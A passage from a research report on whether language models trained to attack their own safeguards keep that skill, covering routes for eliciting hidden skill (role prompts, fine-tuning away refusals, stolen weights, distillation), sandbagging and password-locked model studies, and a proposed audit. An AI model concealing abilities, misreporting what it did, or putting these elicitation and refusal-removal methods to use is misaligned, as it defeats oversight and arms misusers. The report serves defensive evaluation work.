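A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated retraining, L_skill for the copy's error on the unwanted skill, and L_useful for the original model's error on everything it should do well. Unlike ordinary unlearning, this objective directly rewards making the skill hard to restore. But it covers only the retraining that the developer simulates, and a misuser can use other data, more steps or a different learning rate.

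The learning rate alone can change the result. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiment, the comparison model learned the task perfectly only at the larger of two learning rates. A tester who tried only the smaller one could easily have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. A developer who claims that a safeguard resists retraining should therefore state which methods and budgets they tried, and the claim is much more convincing if outsiders were free to choose their own.

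### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large successor to its open-weight model K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

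Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. Each had to take control of real software, such as the Linux kernel, by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. The models received the source code and a short hint, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

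| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 percentage points over K3 without the cuts and 47.7 with them, so the security material accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the rest presumably came from general training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more reinforcement learning than K3 had, covering hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at understanding large programs, planning over many steps and finding its own mistakes will probably get better at exploiting software too.

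Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds makes the effect of the cuts look somewhat smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 90.5% success rate within three attempts would correspond to about 54% on a single attempt, and 81.0% to about 43%. The share of unsolved tasks also doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The cuts clearly weakened the model's hacking ability, but the released model was still very good at hacking.

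Whether the cuts achieved enough depends on what Moonshot wanted. They did not make the model safe in absolute terms. But the released model scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model, and without the cuts it would have scored 4.8 points above it. On this test at least, a modest reduction was enough to keep the release from giving misusers a better hacking tool than they could already download. That is close to Moonshot's stated aim of not having open models extend what attackers can do.

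The case differs from unlearning because Moonshot kept material out of later training and did not try to remove what K3 already knew. Exploiting software is also a different skill from getting past a language model's safeguards, but it is closer to that skill than most of what unlearning researchers study, since both require a model to investigate a target and adapt to what it finds.

A developer can also combine filtering with refusals. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection excluded exploit collections, malware code and practical attack methods from Beam's training data, and also trained the model to refuse certain cybersecurity requests. The report rates Beam's ability to attack without human help as "competent but clearly bounded". The combination is sensible, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because either could be the cause. To find out which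 is responsible, a tester has to measure the model without its refusals. The difference matters because refusals may be easy to undo, whereas missing knowledge has to be learned.

### How far attack skill resembles a fact

Most of the evidence on forgetting and unlearning concerns facts, languages, simple tasks or habits of style. A fact about a dangerous microbe is fairly self-contained, so a model can lose it without becoming worse at arithmetic. Attack skill draws on abilities that a useful model needs anyway, such as understanding how a system interprets instructions, noticing how it reacts and revising a plan that failed. A developer cannot make the model unlearn those abilities without damaging the product. This makes complete removal harder than the results on facts suggest, and the Kimi case is consistent with that.

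A further difficulty is that a good defender has to understand what a disguised request is asking for, and much of that understanding would also help it write one. In the grammar experiment of Luo and colleagues, models could still read the abandoned rules long after they stopped writing with them, even though those rules no longer appeared in training. A defender is more likely to remember what it learned, because safety training keeps showing it attacks and rewarding it for interpreting them correctly. It might never lose this knowledge to the slow drift that eventually eroded the unused grammar.

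Attack skill involves more than recognising attacks, so a model may be able to detect an attack that it couldn't have written. Some of what the attacker learns, such as which approach to try first and when to abandon it, may have little use in defence. That part could plausibly fade or be unlearned, although no one seems to have measured it separately. The specific attacks a model remembers are much like facts, so the results on facts probably apply to them quite well.

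The overlap with general ability is also partly reassuring, because removing residual skill only requires returning the model to its earlier level, not making it unable to attack. And where the skill is easy to relearn, as it is for a small Self-RedTeam model, even complete removal would protect very little.

Whether later training removes a skill or only suppresses it matters much more for a model with attack training on GPT-Red's scale, because a small amount of retraining might restore what an enormous training run produced. The relearning experiments described here used much smaller models and simpler abilities, so a developer who plans to rely on later training to make such a model safe to release would have to run the comparison itself.

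## How the skill could be brought out after release

If later training only hides an attack skill, the danger after release depends on who has enough access to bring it back. Some people can only send the model text and read its replies. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also have the provider retrain the model on examples they supply. Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them, can do whatever their hardware allows. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of commercial model services, likewise separates users who only query a model from users who upload training data.

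The only direct evidence about attack skill comes from studies of prompting. Researchers have studied the other routes using different hidden abilities, such as programming or answering science questions, so any conclusion about attack writing is an inference from those results.

### Through a chat interface

A model that attacks and defends with the same weights writes attacks when given the attacker's role instruction, so knowing that instruction may be enough to bring the skill out. In La Malfa and colleagues' test, finished Self-RedTeam models wrote some working attacks without retraining, though the test did not include the filters a commercial service would add.

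The role instruction for a research model is hardly secret, since the training program needs it to run and Liu and colleagues link to their code on the first page of their paper. A company could keep its instruction private, but other wording might also bring out the skill. Kwon and colleagues revived other trained habits with prompts that differed from the original instruction, though nobody appears to have shown the same for attack writing.

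Liu and colleagues warn that their models, "particularly the attacker role", need additional safeguards against misuse. They suggest a standing instruction to refuse anything resembling the attack template, but concede that it "cannot guarantee comprehensive protection". Zhou and colleagues describe the underlying weakness, which is that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any document it reads as one sequence of tokens, and current models have no separate mechanism to enforce which text has authority. The model therefore has to learn which text to obey, and a shared-weight model has also learned, through rewards, to obey the attacker's role instruction.

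The model's own refusals can't be relied on to block the attack skill. Even in Self-RedTeam's Llama model, which was more prone to refusing than the Qwen models, Liu and colleagues estimate that the attacking role began refusing in fewer than 10% of checkpoints. They suggest that the original model's caution can carry over to the attacking role through the shared weights. In support, they report that a checkpoint that refused to attack gave harmful answers to 26.2% of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 33.2% for one that didn't refuse. But this rate varied across eight checkpoints with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a 7-point difference between two of them is weak evidence.

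A commercial provider can add separate classifiers and close suspicious accounts. If each session independently had a 3% chance of getting through, in line with the best result for Claude's safeguards, a misuser would need about 33 sessions on average to get through once, which would give the provider many chances to notice. But outside evidence about such barriers is limited. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

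Someone who finds the right instruction would probably recover the whole skill and pay only for the queries. Without that instruction or a good substitute, prompting may recover very little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team made two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hide some of their abilities. A second team received these two models and three harmless ones, and spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It classified only one of the five correctly. The first team was trying to defeat the search, and it trained the harder-to-detect model to imitate a weaker one. An attack-trained model is more likely to refuse openly, so its hidden skill could be easier to suspect.

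### Through a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service trains a private copy of a model on a customer's examples and lets the customer use the copy without giving them the weights. The provider can inspect the examples, limit their number and monitor the finished copy. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on commercial services can remove a model's refusals, at an average cost of about $50 per job. Removing refusals should expose an attack skill if nothing else hides it. Otherwise, the model may become willing to attack but still do so badly.

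Experiments with password-locked models tested how easily fine-tuning restores an ability that a model has learned to conceal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, took models with about 7 billion parameters and trained them on two kinds of example:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x, strong answer)}

Here x stands for a problem, the strong answer shows the model's real ability, and the weak answer usually comes from a model with about 1 billion parameters. After this training, the larger model solved problems well when it saw the password and otherwise performed like the small one. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without the password. They knew how well each model could perform, so they could measure how much of its ability they had restored.

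On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability, and four worked nearly as well as 512. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Attacks are usually long texts too, so a few examples might also restore attack skill, but that is an inference.

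When Greenblatt and colleagues locked several subjects with different passwords, demonstrations from one often unlocked others too, but demonstrations from a subject they had not locked did little. By analogy, examples of one kind of attack might bring back other kinds, while training on ordinary tasks might leave the skill hidden.

Fine-tuning did not always restore the full ability. In a task that required the model to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations left it well below its performance with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well. Training on explanations from the strong version of the same model brought it very close to full performance. Demonstrations from a weaker model usually restored only part of an ability, however many the researchers used. Someone who tried to bring out the attack skill by training on outdated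 or clumsy attacks might face the same limit. Examples from the shared-weight model's own attacking role would probably work much better, but someone who could obtain those would have less need to fine-tune.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's answers. One of their methods generated and scored 32,000 answers over a full run, compared with a handful of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor solver that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward. The same difficulty would presumably arise with attack writing, because reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional working attack to reward, and a model that refuses every time never produces one.

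In a toy task, 18-million-parameter models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. A model that is trained to attack its safeguards and later learns to refuse is more like the second group, which was easier to unlock.

Taylor and colleagues later tested the approach on larger models. In the second phase of their contest, the searching team could fine-tune the suspect models. For each test, the team trained the model repeatedly on a single worked solution written by a stronger Claude model. This fully restored the ability that one model, Cedar, had concealed on many tests. Another model, Oak, had concealed its ability only on a set of hacking exercises. The team ran out of time to try those, but a later analysis found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage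 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training did more than uncover what Oak was hiding.

Training on unrelated tests brought out hidden ability only when the model hid its ability broadly. Training on one worked science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but similar attempts did not raise Oak's. A model that attacks only under one role instruction seems more like Oak, since it hides a single skill and performs normally elsewhere. If so, someone trying to misuse the model would need examples of attacks, which a provider is more likely to recognise than examples of ordinary work.

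Training the models not to refuse also failed to bring out their hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests got worse. Earlier researchers had restored hidden abilities this way, often with training examples that more closely resembled the tests. So if an attack-trained model produces poor attacks after someone removes its refusals, it may still be capable of better ones.

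Harmless models sometimes improved after one demonstration too. The clearest case was tic-tac-toe, where the computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Similarly, a model trained on one successful attack might copy it against an unchanging target and appear to have recovered a skill it never had.

Both groups of researchers trained models they controlled and did not have to get examples past a commercial provider. Their results suggest that limiting the size of an upload would offer little protection, because one example can be enough. A provider would have to recognise the content of the examples or notice what the finished copy does.

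### With the weights

Someone who has the weights can work without the provider screening their training examples, recording their requests or closing their account. They can put the role instruction wherever the original training put it, make as many attempts as they like, and test the results against other models on the same machine. If prompting fails, they can retrain the model by any method, and return to the original copy if an attempt damages the model.

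Experiments on password-locked models are the most relevant evidence for cases where a misuser has the weights, because the researchers who unlocked those models also had full control of the weights. By the same reasoning, restoring a suppressed attack skill in a small model would probably cost very little, though nobody has shown this. With a very large model, the main expense may be the hardware needed to run and retrain it. If later training had removed the skill, having the weights would give a misuser little advantage over starting from another capable model.

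Someone with full access can also compare the released weights with a public starting model. If one model was trained as both attacker and defender, its difference from the starting model combines what it learned in both roles and in later training. Isolating the attacker's part would be a research problem in itself, and someone who wants to misuse the model has little reason to try when the role instruction may already separate the two behaviours.

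Stealing a closed model gives a thief the same powers over it that publication would give everyone, but the thief must first get past the developer's security. Theft could also be worse than release, because if the developer trained its attacker separately, the thief might get that model too. A model like GPT-Red attacks by default, so nobody would have to bring out the skill. The thief might also find role instructions and versions of the model without refusals. Publishing only the defender protects against misuse of the released model, but not against a thief who reaches the developer's other files.

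### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by sending it many requests and training another model on the replies without the developer's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns in which three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

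A joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes a larger pattern. It names the same three companies, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the private reasoning that its models do before answering. This reasoning can help a copier reproduce an ability that the final answers only partly reveal.

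These accounts come from the affected companies and their government, and the evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic cites internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI linked part of the campaign against it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. The evidence that large-scale copying took place is stronger than the evidence for who was behind each campaign.

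Anthropic says the copiers wanted abilities including coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, but does not list attack writing among them. A copy learns from the original model's outputs, and ordinary coding answers contain few attacks, so training on them would probably transfer little attack skill. It could still improve general abilities that are useful for attacking. Both points are inferences, as nobody appears to have tested whether attack skill passes to a copy this way.

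Someone who wanted to copy the attack skill itself would first have to bring it out thousands of times by prompting. If they needed 10,000 examples and 3% of their requests got past the safeguards, they would have to send about 330,000 requests, more than twice DeepSeek's total but only about a tenth of Moonshot's. A large company could send that many, but they would all be the kind of request that providers watch for. A company with those resources could also train its own attacker, with much less risk of discovery.

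Anthropic argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If attack skill passed to a copy, the copy might therefore use it more readily than the original would, and publishing the copy would make that skill available to anyone.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences reduced the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. If 16 million exchanges were reduced by that much, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. Even the lower figure is about the size of DeepSeek's campaign, so a determined copier with a narrow aim might still collect enough.

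### Recovering remembered attacks

Someone misusing the model might also recover attacks that it saw or wrote during training, even if it can't write new ones. There is no obvious reason why a defender model that received attacks only as inputs would reproduce them.

Models can sometimes recite such inputs anyway. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Several questions from its public training data appeared word for word in the samples, although training had rewarded the model only for answering them.

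Barbero and colleagues also compared how likely the model was to generate each question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions had become more likely, in some cases going from about once in 100 billion samples to once in 100,000. They don't know what causes the increase, but part of it could come from the model adapting to the general form of the questions.

Exact matches can greatly understate what a model remembers. In another experiment, on supervised fine-tuning data, Barbero and colleagues compared texts by both meaning and spelling. They estimate that matching by spelling missed at least nine-tenths of the recoverable material, because small changes, such as different numbers in a mathematics problem, lowered the match score. A paraphrased attack could still be usable, though some attacks may depend on their exact wording.

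Recovered material can also help train other models. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on 57,000 mathematics questions, had it generate more questions, and selected 57,000 of those. A fresh base model trained on the selected questions did about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as one trained on the originals. The generated set could include new questions in the same style, so this doesn't prove that the first model remembered the originals. But new attacks in the style of the old ones might be just as useful to someone building an attacker.

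There is some evidence that models remember less of their training data after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment in which 64 of the 640 training prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model came from a mathematics benchmark. After reinforcement learning, tests based on the model's prediction errors could barely distinguish these problems from 64 it had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning left a far stronger trace. The tests seem to have relied on the written solutions, which played no part in the reward, so the result is compatible with the finding that models can remember the questions. A developer who wants a defender to remember fewer attacks may still have some reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

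Recognising that a prompt was used in training is easier than recovering its text. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies training prompts by comparing a model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, looking for changes in its success rate and in how it responds. Someone with a list of attacks might use a similar comparison to learn which ones the defender had trained against, but couldn't recover an unknown attack this way.

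A shared-weight model may also remember attacks because it wrote them and was rewarded for the successful ones. The closest evidence concerns false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked errors that six models made while reasoning toward correct, rewarded answers. They turned each error into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose the error before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for similar errors on questions outside the training set. The models retained errors they had immediately corrected just as well as the others.

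The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where few answers earned a reward. Rare successes also change the weights most in self-play, so a shared-weight model might best remember the attacks that succeeded least often. This inference rests on a small effect on how well models recognize facts, and choosing a statement from a list is much easier than writing a whole attack.

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on unrelated facts made models reveal more of the personal information they had already memorised. The largest model had the largest absolute increase. If memorised attacks behave similarly, harmless further training could make them easier to recover.

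Barbero and colleagues' method requires control over the raw format of the input. People who run a model themselves have that control, but customers of a closed service normally don't. The method therefore doesn't directly apply to a defender like GPT-5.6 while its weights stay private.

The table lists these routes and the evidence for each. "Shown" means researchers have demonstrated the step with attack skill, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from other abilities.

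| Access or route | Main obstacle | Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Refusals, classifiers and account closures | Shown, without a provider's filters: finished Self-RedTeam models wrote working attacks on request | Whether they attack better than before training, and how well commercial filters would stop them |
| Fine-tuning service | Screening of examples and monitoring of the finished copy | Inferred: Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues often restored other abilities with one example | Whether a few attacks would restore attack skill, and whether a provider would notice |
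| Published weights | Hardware and technical knowledge | Shown for prompting; inferred for retraining | The cost for very large models, and how much skill later training leaves |
| Stolen weights | The developer's security | Inferred: a thief could do the same as with published weights | Whether the thief would also get a separate attacker or the role instructions |
| Copying through outputs | Refusals, plus detection of mass requests | Inferred: Anthropic and OpenAI report large-scale copying or extraction aimed at other abilities | Whether attack skill passes to a copy |
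| Recovery of remembered attacks | Control over the raw input, which usually requires the weights | Inferred: Barbero and colleagues recovered mathematics questions that a model had seen only as inputs | How many attacks a model remembers, and how many still work |

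## How to test a model for leftover attack skill

A before-and-after test would resolve several of these uncertainties, and the methods for it already exist. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the task as two common ways to elicit an ability. The audit proposed here needs both, because prompting may miss a hidden skill and fine-tuning may teach the model a skill it didn't have. Nobody appears to have run the full audit on an attack-trained model.

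### The procedure

1. Before adversarial-role training begins, the developer saves a copy of the model. Later it also saves the finished model and, if there is one, the separately trained attacker. When the roles share weights, the last checkpoint from self-play takes the attacker's place.
2. The tester chooses target models and harmful goals that played no part in the training, and splits the goals into two groups. The first group is for trying out prompts and training settings, and the second is only for the final scores.
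3. Each saved model writes attacks in response to an ordinary request. All of them get the same number of attempts, the same number of practice queries and the same view of the target's replies.
4. The tester repeats this with the attacker's role instruction and several rewordings of it, and keeps the wording that works best for each model on the first group of goals.
5. The tester fine-tunes fresh copies of each model on the same small sets of example attacks and tests them again.
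6. A judge that played no part in the training scores every attempt, and people check a sample without knowing which model wrote which attack.

The whole audit takes place on computers that cannot reach the internet or anyone else's models, because the fifth step may produce a better attacker than any the developer already has.

Testing the trained attacker checks whether the audit can detect attack skill. If the attacker scores no better than the earlier model, the targets or the judge may be unsuitable, and a low score for the finished model is weak evidence that no attack skill is left.

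The example attacks in the fifth step should come from an outside source, and neither model should have seen them before. If the finished model wrote them during self-play, it may remember them and so seem to learn faster than the earlier model. The examples should also be good, because poor ones may bring out only part of a skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with other abilities.

If the developer did a lot of other training afterwards, it could also have made the finished model a better attacker. A developer who can afford it should therefore give a second copy of the earlier model all the same training except the attacker's reward. This would cost little for a model the size of Self-RedTeam's.

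### Three measurements

Let P be a model's attack success rate with the best prompt, and let F be its rate after fine-tuning. The tester first measures residual skill by subtracting the earlier model's rate from the finished model's, once using P and once using F.

The second is the gap between prompted and fine-tuned performance:

gap = F − P

A large gap in the finished model could mean that fine-tuning uncovered a hidden skill, taught a new one or removed refusals. Comparing it with the earlier model's gap helps separate these explanations, because the earlier model was fine-tuned on the same examples but had no attack training.

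The third is savings. The tester chooses a success rate that neither model reaches by prompting alone, then finds how many examples, n, each needs to reach it:

savings = 1 − n(finished) ÷ n(earlier)

Savings of 0 mean attack training gave the finished model no head start, and savings close to 1 mean it needs very few examples compared with the earlier model. If effort is counted in examples, savings equal 1 − q, where q is the ratio of the effort needed to restore a skill to the effort needed to learn it afresh. Savings can be negative, for instance if the finished model has learned to refuse so firmly that the first examples only make it willing to try.

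### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer trains one model to attack and defend, then trains it further to refuse. The tester gives each version 550 attempts in each test.

| Test | Earlier model | Finished model | Last self-play checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Role instruction | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| After training on 64 examples | 20% | 31% | 36% |
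| Examples needed to reach 30% | 400 | 60 | 0 |

With an ordinary request, the finished model seems slightly worse at attacking than the earlier one. With the role instruction, the residual skill is 6 percentage points, and with fine-tuning it is 11. Fine-tuning adds 13 points to the finished model's score and 8 to the earlier model's, so most of the finished model's gain would probably have happened without attack training. Savings are 1 − 60/400, or 0.85.

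With 64 examples, the finished model nearly regains its success rate from the end of self-play, while the earlier model is still far behind. Later training has therefore hidden much of the attack skill without removing it.

The number of attempts comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For rates of 12% and 18%, n is about 550 attempts per model. Telling 12% from 15% takes about 2,000 attempts, while telling 12% from 30% takes fewer than 80. With 100 requests per model, the number La Malfa and colleagues used to compare attackers, a tester would detect the difference between 12% and 18% only about a fifth of the time.

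The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Ten attempts at one goal therefore provide less information than ten attempts at different goals. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per goal and ρ is the correlation between them. With 55 goals, ten attempts at each and a correlation of 0.3, 550 attempts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. Giving both models the same goals recovers some of this loss, because a hard goal is then hard for both.

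Even with 550 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 2 to 10 points. If both models had scored 12%, the interval would still extend about 4 points on either side of zero. A developer who wants to claim that no skill remains should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and make enough attempts to rule it out.

Other results would lead to different conclusions:

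| Residual skill with prompts | Residual skill after fine-tuning | Savings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About zero | About zero | About zero | No leftover skill, provided the trained attacker did clearly better |
| Positive | About the same | High | The skill is available on request, and later training has not hidden it |
| About zero | Positive | High | Later training suppressed the skill |
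| About zero | About zero | High | The skill is still there, but the tester used so many examples that the earlier model caught up |
| Negative | About zero | Zero or negative | The finished model refuses more but has no extra ability |

If both models succeed 60% of the time in every test, residual skill is zero, but the finished model is still a capable attacker. A release decision therefore also needs the finished model's absolute success rate and a comparison with other available models.

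### How hard to push

A tester who gives up too early will underestimate what a determined misuser could do. OpenAI tried to avoid this mistake before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a misuser with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

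They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they then trained the model on specialist data and with a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also blocked websites with solutions.

The fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most tests, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models on most of the biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this comparison, but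 the design is still useful.

The results also show three problems an audit of attack skill would face. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. On simulated network attacks, every model scored zero without hints, so the test could not distinguish between them. Finally, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same fine-tuning, so they underestimated what those models could do. This was cautious for their purpose because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In an audit of leftover skill, fine-tuning only the finished model would make the skill look larger than it was.

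Most people who misuse models have far less than a million dollars, and a small amount of fine-tuning can reveal much more than prompting. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They compared five methods that changed only the input with six that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

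One version at first answered 26% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best input method raised its score to 28%, and the best tampering method raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input method on 64 of the 65 versions, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed a private input method, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

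A test that uses only prompts gives a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Fine-tuning usually gives a more cautious estimate, even for a closed model whose users can't change the weights, though another method might draw out worse behaviour still. For attack skill, fine-tuning could also overestimate what a user could achieve with prompts, because the training examples may teach the model something new.

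The training settings matter as much as the amount of training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine tampering methods to 21 open-weight models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how readily and usefully it answered harmful requests. With the most effective method, every model, including those with defences against tampering, scored at least 0.74.

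One of these defences seemed to work well in a weaker test, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. It reduced Qwen3-8B's score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82. Auditors should therefore try several amounts of training and search equally hard for good settings for each model.

Too much fine-tuning can also make the results misleading. Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, Qwen3-8B's score on this test fell from 59% to 18%, although the model still appeared very harmful when measured for harmfulness. A model that impaired would be of little practical use as an attacker, so the tester should check general ability after each training run.

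### Whether faster learning is evidence of a hidden skill

The closest support for using savings comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues' *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They built five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different bad habit, such as agreeing with flawed reasoning or leaving out warnings. Each version showed its habit only when told nobody would review its answers. For each version, they also trained a control on the same kinds of prompt, but always with good answers.

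Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the models with hidden habits from their controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both on 450 open examples of the habit. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, the model that already had the habit learned it faster than its control in all five pairs. This difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters, because neither model learned anything, or too many, because the controls caught up. A tester who fine-tunes every parameter could therefore find little difference in learning speed even when a model has a hidden skill.

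They also tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a naturally occurring habit of claiming to have run code when it hadn't. When they trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model's score for this habit reached 64% of its score with the full adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

These experiments measured habits, and a model needs more than a habit to write a successful attack. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often their method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. But the method needs little compute. Their runs on the smaller models took 14 to 89 GPU-minutes each. An audit that compared two models at seven training-set sizes, with three runs per model at each size, would need 42 runs. At that rate, they would take about 10 to 62 GPU-hours, not counting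 the attack tests.

Research on abilities also suggests that a little training can bring out a skill a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could produce up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example.

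But the number of examples is an imperfect measure of that information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, warn that neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates the two cases. They propose measuring what a model absorbs during training in bits:

excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the answer to example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average number of bits the fully trained model needs for a new example. Suppose four examples take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits, and the trained model needs an average of 4 bits for a new one. The model has learned 24 − 4 × 4 = 8 bits of information that help it with new examples.

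If the finished model reaches the same attack success rate as the earlier model after absorbing far fewer bits, it probably had some of the skill already. Early on, a model may partly be learning the format of the examples, so the tester should first teach both models that format with harmless text. The measure also tracks how well a model predicts someone else's attacks, which may differ from how well it writes its own, so it supplements the success rates but can't replace them.

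### Looking for traces inside the model

A tester who has both the earlier and the finished weights can also compare the two models' internal signals without asking either to write an attack. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their internal activations:

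δ = average of (h after − h before)

Here h is the model's activation at one of the first few positions in the text. They translated δ into related words and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. An AI agent then used the results to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

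Those models had narrow training, for example on false facts about baking. When the training mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average score dropped so low that it usually failed to identify even the general topic. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. Self-RedTeam's training also includes ordinary conversation, so its traces would probably be harder to find than those in most of the test models.

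In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with mixed training data. They compared the scores the two models gave each possible next word, and counted which words fine-tuning most often made more likely. Their method worked better than the earlier one even when the data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. In models with many implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

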